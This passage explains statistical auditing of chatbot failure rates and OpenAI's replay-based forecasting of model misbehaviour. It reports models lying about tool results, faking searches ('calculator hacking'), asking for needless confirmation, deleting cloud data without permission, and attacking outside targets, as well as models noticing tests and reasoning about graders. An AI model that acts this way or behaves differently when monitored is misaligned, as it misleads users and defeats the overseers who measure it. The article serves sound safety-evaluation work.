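The auditor can make a prediction without describing the process by assuming that the conversations of both months are exchangeable. Next month's conversations are then in the same position as this month's unread ones. Suppose the 3,000 sampled conversations and next month's 10,000,000 contain k failures in total. The chance that all k fall in next month's traffic is

(10,000,000 / 10,003,000) × (9,999,999 / 10,002,999) × …, with k factors.

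This drops to 5% when k is about 9,980. After a clean sample, the auditor can therefore predict with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of next month's conversations will fail, the same limit as for the closed log.

An auditor who plans to repeat the audit may want to predict the number of failures in the next sample. The *beta-binomial distribution* treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start, updates them by Bayes' rule after x failures in n conversations, and averages over the rates that remain plausible. The probability of j failures in the next m conversations is

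P(j) = C(x + j, j) × C(n + m − x − j, m − j) / C(n + m + 1, m).

After 6 failures in 3,000 conversations, the 95% range for the next 3,000 conversations is 1 to 16 failures. An auditor who finds 14 the next month therefore has little evidence that the chatbot got worse. After a sample of 3,000 with no failures, the next sample of 3,000 has about a 6% chance of containing four or more, even if nothing has changed.

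Zwart uses binomial and beta-binomial distributions in this way to predict how often a deployed classifier will give an answer, defer or make a mistake over a limited future period. For severity scores, the method in *Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2025) predicts the average of a future batch. If old and new cases are exchangeable, then when their scores are sorted together by size, every arrangement of old and new is equally likely. The method looks for limits on the new average that hold for at least 95% of these arrangements. It can give useful limits even when the labeled sample is smaller than the new batch.

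Exchangeability had a solid basis within the closed log because the auditor chose at random which conversations to read. But nobody randomly assigns conversations to March or April, so Zwart excludes any shift in the traffic from the guarantees.

### A limit on how far the traffic can move

A more cautious auditor assumes that the traffic can change, but only by a limited amount. The *total variation distance* between two months is the largest difference in any category of conversations' share of traffic. If the distance is 5%, a category with 0.1% of this month's traffic can have at most 5.1% of next month's. The conversations that fail are one such category, so a limit of 0.1% on this month's failure rate becomes a limit of 5.1% on next month's.

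This limit is high because it allows for the case where every conversation in the new 5% fails. To certify 0.2% for next month, the auditor would have to know that at most 0.1% of the traffic will change.

The distance is also hard to measure. Few long conversations are identical, so a word-for-word comparison makes the two months look almost completely different. Grouping conversations by topic and language gives a smaller figure but misses changes within each group. If the topic shares change by 2%, the true distance is at least 2% and could be much larger.

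For rare failures, it is more useful to assume a limit on how much any kind of conversation's share of traffic can grow. If no share more than doubles, and the chatbot handles each kind as before, the failure rate can at most double, from 0.1% to 0.2%. This assumes that next month brings no new kinds of conversation. If 1% of next month's traffic is of new kinds, the failure rate could reach about 1.2%, since all of those conversations might fail.

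### New inputs, new models and users who react

How reasonable these premises are depends on what changes. Users may send different inputs because a tax deadline is approaching or because the operator has added file uploads. If the model is the same, the auditor can apply the old failure rates for long and short conversations to the new mix, as when estimating the failure rate of hidden traffic. If long conversations fail at 2% and short ones at 0.1%, the predicted overall rate rises from about 0.2% to 0.29% when long conversations grow from 5% to 10% of the traffic. This doesn't work for kinds of input missing from the old log.

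A new model can change the failure rate even if the inputs stay the same. The old labels then describe replies from a model no longer in use. The operator can collect new evidence by sending old conversations to the new model, as OpenAI does in its forecasts.

Users also react to the system and to its audit results. Suppose one person finds a prompt that gets past the chatbot's refusals and uses it ten times in a month, so a sample of 3,000 conversations would probably miss it. The person then posts the prompt on a forum, and the next month 50,000 conversations use it, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate. People who read in an audit that fewer than 0.1% of conversations fail may also stop checking the answers, or start asking questions where a mistake would do more harm.

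### Is a certificate about the past useless?

Operators and regulators mostly make decisions about the future, such as whether to keep a chatbot running or let it answer medical questions. A critic could therefore say that a limit on last month's failure rate doesn't help them. Deming came close to this view in 1941, when he argued that data have no meaning until someone interprets them and that every interpretation is a prediction.

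Deming's example was a certificate from the US National Bureau of Standards, which gave an electrical resistor's value as 9.9999 ohms, correct within 0.005%. He read this as a prediction of how the resistor would behave after the Bureau returned it. When apparatus was too poor for anyone to risk a prediction, the Bureau could instead issue a report, which recorded only how the apparatus had behaved in the laboratory. The auditor's certificate is a report in this sense, because it records only how the AI system has already behaved.

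The objection does not apply to decisions about the past, however, and Deming made an exception for inventories used in taxation. If a contract promises that fewer than 0.1% of each month's conversations will fail, the customer needs to know whether the operator kept the promise in March. A regulator considering a fine also needs to know what already happened, as does a court determining how many users received harmful advice.

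One certificate isn't enough for decisions about the future, as the critic says, but audits can test predictions. If an operator forecast in February that its new model would fail in at most 0.05% of March's conversations, an auditor can show that the forecast was wrong by randomly sampling March's conversations, however the operator made the forecast. A series of successful forecasts gives some reason to trust the next. The Bureau relied on experience of this kind. Its margin for the resistor was 50 times as wide as the variation between repeated measurements, and engineers chose it after many years of work with similar resistors.

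Building such a record takes a long time. If monthly failure rates are exchangeable, next month's rate is equally likely to take any place in the ranking when it is added to the months so far. After 19 months with known failure rates, the next month has a 5% chance of being the worst yet. After one month, the chance is 50%, no matter how many conversations that month contained. The operator may well replace the model several times in 19 months, and the months would then probably not be exchangeable.

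### Rolling audits and the harm between them

Repeated audits also limit how long a rise in the failure rate can go unnoticed. Suppose the normal rate is 0.1%, and the auditor can label either 700 conversations a week or 3,000 a month. The auditor raises an alarm at four or more failures in a weekly sample, or seven or more in a monthly one. Either plan gives a false alarm about once every three years. The table shows the average results when the rate jumps at the start of a period and reviewers label each sample as soon as the period ends.

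| New failure rate | Weeks to alarm, weekly plan | Extra failures by then | Weeks to alarm, monthly plan | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 6.2 | 29,000 | 5.4 | 25,000 |
| 0.5% | 2.2 | 20,000 | 4.3 | 40,000 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 23,000 | 4.3 | 90,000 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 230,000 | 4.3 | 990,000 |

Weekly samples greatly reduce the harm from large jumps, because one small sample is enough to reveal them. They don't help with a rise to 0.3%, because the delay in detecting it depends mainly on the total number of labels. A jump to 10% causes 230,000 extra failures before the first weekly sample, so the operator also needs faster signals, such as complaints or an automatic grader that scores every conversation. These signals give poor estimates of the failure rate, but they can prompt the auditor to draw a sample early.

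Each sample draws from the whole week's log, so it can catch faults that have already ended. If every conversation in one hour failed, the week's failure rate would rise to about 0.7%, and the weekly sample would have about a 70% chance of triggering the alarm.

Pinterest labels far more items and looks for smaller changes. Dobi and colleagues compare the average daily estimates from two seven-day periods. If each day's estimate has standard error σ and the errors are independent, the difference between the two averages has standard error σ√(2/7). For an 80% chance of detecting a change in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the change must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times as large as that. Let h = 1.96σ be the half-width of a daily 95% interval, and θ₀ the normal rate. The smallest change that the comparison can reliably detect, as a share of θ₀, is then

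(2.8 / 1.96) × √(2/7) × h/θ₀ ≈ 0.76 × h/θ₀.

With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5%. Its system alerts an employee when a policy's weekly shift exceeds the threshold for that policy. An auditor who labeled 3,000 random chatbot conversations every day could detect a 27% change in the failure rate if that rate was normally 1%. If it was normally 0.1%, the auditor could detect only changes of 86% or more, and detecting a 6% change would take about 620,000 labels a day.

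Dobi and colleagues treat this formula as a best case, because the errors on different days are often correlated. If ρ_ℓ is the correlation between estimates ℓ days apart, the variance of a weekly average is multiplied by

1 + 2 Σ (1 − ℓ/7) ρ_ℓ, summed over ℓ = 1 to 6.

For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring days and halves with each further day, this factor is about 2.4, and the standard error of the weekly average is 56% larger than the formula assumes. Pinterest therefore uses past data to check what size of change it can detect. In many policy areas, sampling causes less of the daily movement than shifts in the mix of topics and labels on ambiguous cases do, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce the movement from these two sources.

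A monthly average can also hide a change that has already begun. Suppose a sample of 3,000 conversations contains 30 failures, 28 of them from the last three days of the month. The 1% estimate is valid for the month, but over 9% of the about 300 conversations sampled from those three days failed. Deming criticised means and standard errors for discarding the order of the results, and preferred simple charts that keep it. A confidence sequence doesn't solve this problem, because it allows repeated looks at one fixed log, while each week's log has its own failure rate.

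### Releasing a new version to a random share of users

An operator with a new model can first give it to a random 5% of users. Those users are a simple random sample, so their failure rate estimates what the rate would have been if everyone had used the new model during the same period. A trial with volunteers, employees or customers in one country wouldn't justify that conclusion. A small release also limits the harm. If the new model fails in 10% of conversations, a week's trial causes about 12,000 failures, while a full release would cause about 230,000 in the same week.

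The other 95% of users, who still use the old version, provide a comparison. Suppose the new version fails at 0.4%, twice last month's rate, but the old version also fails at 0.4% this week because a tax deadline has brought harder questions. The new version is then probably not the cause of the rise. A comparison between months could not have shown this. If the old version fails at 1% and the auditor labels one conversation from each of 3,000 users in each group, the auditor has about a 90% chance of detecting a rate of 2% for the new version, but only about a 10% chance of detecting 1.2%.

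The comparison assumes that the version one user has doesn't affect other users' conversations. This can be wrong for attacks, because people are less likely to discover and share a prompt that defeats the new version while only 5% of users have it. The failure rate in a small release may therefore be lower than it would be in a full release, even in the same week.

The estimate also applies only to the period of the trial. Deming accepted that randomly assigning one clinic's patients to two treatments can establish, with a known risk of error, that the treatments differ at that clinic. But he thought every such result depended on the time, place and circumstances of the test, and he knew of no statistical method for extending the results of a drug trial to longer use. A chatbot version tested in August, for example, will have received few homework questions like those that arrive in September.

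To prepare for conditions that a trial doesn't cover, Deming recommended testing in widely different settings chosen by experts. He argued that a wheat trial on fields drawn at random from all the world's farmland would be nearly useless, because it would give a worldwide average without showing on which soils one variety did better. The operator could likewise test the new version separately on homework, medical questions and very long conversations, including kinds that were rare during the trial. The results would show where the new version is weak, but to predict next month's overall failure rate from them, the operator would still have to assume how common each kind will be.

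## How well sampled traffic has predicted later behaviour

In a study OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams and colleagues used samples of ChatGPT conversations with older models to predict how often newer ones would misbehave, then measured the actual rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the model they studied most closely, most forecasts were within a factor of two of the measured rate. Overall, though, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the rates would not change.

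### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called *deployment simulation*, starts with user messages drawn uniformly at random from the old model's recent traffic. Software deletes everything after each message in its conversation. The new model writes the next reply, and an automatic grader checks it for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies.

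Suppose a user discussed a tax form with the old model and then asked whether she could deduct a laptop. The new model receives the whole discussion, including the old model's answers, and replies to the laptop question. The replay stops there, so it can't show how she would have responded. Williams and colleagues simulated further turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

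Their filtered sample of 1.3 million conversations included about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others concern deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts in March, before the release, and replaced them on April 20 after improving their software. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until April 21.

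### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
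| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its worst error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

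A simple alternative to the replay is to forecast that each rate will stay where it was under the previous model. Across the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4, the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods. The largest error is a factor of 21 for the replay and about 5 for the no-change forecast.

The registered test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases. The replay scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. To see how much of the difference could be chance, Williams and colleagues reversed the signs of the categories' score differences in every possible combination. About 66% of the combinations favoured the replay at least as much as the real data did (p = 0.66), so the test gives no evidence that the replay was better overall.

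Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a simple forecast can achieve a high correlation here, because rates vary widely between categories, from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 alone, and rare kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay rare. Across that model's 20 categories, the no-change forecast had a correlation of about 0.87, compared with about 0.88 for the replay.

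The replay did better where rates changed a lot. In the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, its prediction was closer than the no-change forecast in eight. This comparison somewhat favors the replay, since it includes only categories in which the no-change forecast was badly wrong, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

Williams and colleagues also compared the replay with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of harmful content across three releases, giving 27 changes to predict. Thirteen of these were changes by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay got the direction right for 12 of them, including all four for GPT-5.4, while the difficult prompts got seven right. Of the 14 smaller changes, the replay got eight right, little better than chance. The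 Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 12 out of 13 as 92% but left out the comparison with the no-change forecast.

The replay also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's rates than the difficult prompts did (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The corrections made both rival forecasts look better.

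OpenAI ran the study on its own models and private traffic, so outsiders can't repeat it. It also used one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade both the replays and the real replies, and a mistake the grader makes on both doesn't show up as a forecasting error. Suppose a kind of misbehaviour occurs in 2 of 100,000 replayed replies and 10 of 100,000 real ones. If the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 50 good replies per 100,000, the measured rates are about 52 and 60, and the forecast appears to be wrong by a factor of 1.15 when the true factor is 5.

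### Finding misbehaviour that nobody has measured

A no-change forecast can't predict a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has measured, but a replay may reveal it. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour on a replay of that release, and concluded that the search would have found calculator hacking in advance.

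The same kind of search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic. The researchers' resulting limit of about 0.003% depends on two assumptions, that there were at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour and that the search would notice any that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A kind with a rate of 0.00286% would occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. By the union bound, the chance of missing at least one of ten such kinds is at most 5%. The second assumption is the weak point, because the researchers' only example of the search finding something new is calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

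OpenAI doesn't expect the replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Changed traffic and an unfaithful replay

A forecast can fail because users' messages change or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own traffic after the release. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages from GPT-5.2's traffic in the replay, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it answers messages from its own traffic there, and r(5.4) the actual rate. Then

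r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right measures the effect of changed traffic by comparing old and new traffic under the same replay conditions. The second measures the replay's faithfulness by comparing replayed and real replies on the same traffic. Suppose the replayed rate were 20 per 100,000 on old traffic and 30 on new traffic, and the actual rate on new traffic were 60. The forecast would then be a third of the actual rate, with changed traffic accounting for a factor of two-thirds and the unfaithful replay for a factor of one-half. The two errors can also partly cancel, if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

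With a perfectly faithful replay, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The unfaithful replay must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay used different software from the live service to generate replies, a difference they have since corrected. Tool use is also hard to replay, because a web search may not return the same results as it did originally.

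The small effect of changed traffic is encouraging, but it was measured for only one release, under favourable conditions. The old messages were from December and January, the new ones were from March, and both came from users of the same product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model could manage people's bank accounts, for example, the old log would contain few requests like the ones it would receive.

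Traffic also changes while the same model is in use. For the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more between weeks under one model than between models, although the largest changes were between models. Part of the weekly variation is sampling noise. GPT-5.2's 200,000 conversations cover about seven weeks, so a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear in the sample only once or twice a week. OpenAI also changed the model's standing instructions during these periods, which may have changed its behaviour even when users' messages stayed the same.

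The weekly variation led Williams and colleagues to suspect they should have sampled only the most recent traffic. They had used a longer period to cover more kinds of conversation and reduce the influence of any one season.

### Whether a model can recognise a replay

Unlike a sample from a closed log, a replay produces new replies, so the model might detect the test and behave better. To measure this risk, Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or tests. It classified as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each of six groups of conventional tests.

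The copy relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures measure what a model can recognise when asked, which may differ from what it recognises while answering. Williams and colleagues also searched the answering model's private reasoning for *metagaming*, meaning thoughts about how someone will grade or monitor it. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replays, and between 0.8% and 76% of cases in the conventional tests. Explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays, and 27% of the tests for scheming. By both measures, replays of ordinary chat were much closer to real use than the conventional tests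 were.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since published forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) used replayed GPT-5.4 traffic to estimate that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break the company's harassment policy. It described the method as experimental and warned of bias that is sometimes significant.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how accurate those forecasts were. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the company had changed its software too much to compare them fairly with GPT-5.5's real traffic. The harassment figures suggest how large the changes were. The July card forecasts 8.6 cases per 100,000 replies for the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of April's forecast for GPT-5.5, yet it reports no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of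 the drop must therefore come from the way OpenAI measured harassment.

The July forecasts compare a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that errors common to both cancel out. They predict that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful replies about mental health will fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm in each category and didn't correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, about two could appear significant by chance.

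Before the release, OpenAI also checked how faithful the replay was by having GPT-5.5 answer messages from its own traffic again. The replayed rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar misbehaviour. Such a check can reveal a faulty replay in time to fix it, but it can't show how traffic will change after the release.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

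Coding agents are harder to replay because they edit files and send requests to other systems. An unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent. In tests on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. A judge that saw a real run and a replayed one mistook the replay for the real run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. When the simulator worked without those materials and network access, the judge made that mistake 11.6% of the time.

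The July card contains one rough check of such a forecast. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of the new model, it saw increases "of similar magnitude". Some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on the old model's traffic.

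OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If the flags are independent, the difference is nearly four standard errors and so is unlikely to be due to chance. The card does not compare this forecast with Astra's later behaviour. Its section on harmful content reports only tests with difficult prompts and gives no forecast for ChatGPT.

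Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility that it was being tested more often, in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. Astra might therefore have behaved better in the replay than it would in real work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but the exclusion could have missed tasks in which a model recognized a possible test without mentioning it.

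A replay of everyday work also provides little evidence about situations that rarely occur in it. The September card includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they explicitly banned internet access, it did so in 2 of 500.

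### Certified detectors that met unfamiliar groups

OpenAI's forecasts have no statistical guarantee. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested how methods that do have one perform when new cases differ from the old. They studied detectors that answer when they are confident and otherwise leave the case to a person. The methods use labeled cases to set how confident a detector must be to answer, so that its error rate on the cases it answers stays within a chosen limit. The guarantee is that the error rate will exceed this limit in at most 10% of trials.

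In one experiment, Zhou and Wang created six artificial groups of cases that differed in difficulty and error rate. When they divided all the cases at random between setting the threshold and testing it, two certified methods exceeded the budget in at most 1% of trials. When they set the threshold on three groups and tested it on the other three, the same methods exceeded the budget in 9% to 30% of trials. The mathematics had not changed, so the increase came from the unfamiliar groups.

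Results on real data were mixed. Detectors of AI-generated images exceeded the budget in 2% to 6% of trials on images from unfamiliar generators, which is within the allowance. For detectors that identify faulty machines by their sound, the figure rose from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% with three of the four scoring methods tested. Valves, a difficult type of machine, accounted for essentially all of these failures. With one of the scoring methods, the detector exceeded its budget in 63% of trials on unfamiliar valves and in none of the other trials.

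A chatbot's operator faces the same danger if next month's users send a kind of request that is missing from the log. Zhou and Wang tried to guard against this by calculating a threshold for each known group and using the strictest. In the artificial experiment, this reduced failures to between 0% and 7% of trials. But at an error budget of 10%, the share of cases the detector answered fell from 62% to 2%. The method also gives no guarantee for a new group that is harder than all the known ones.
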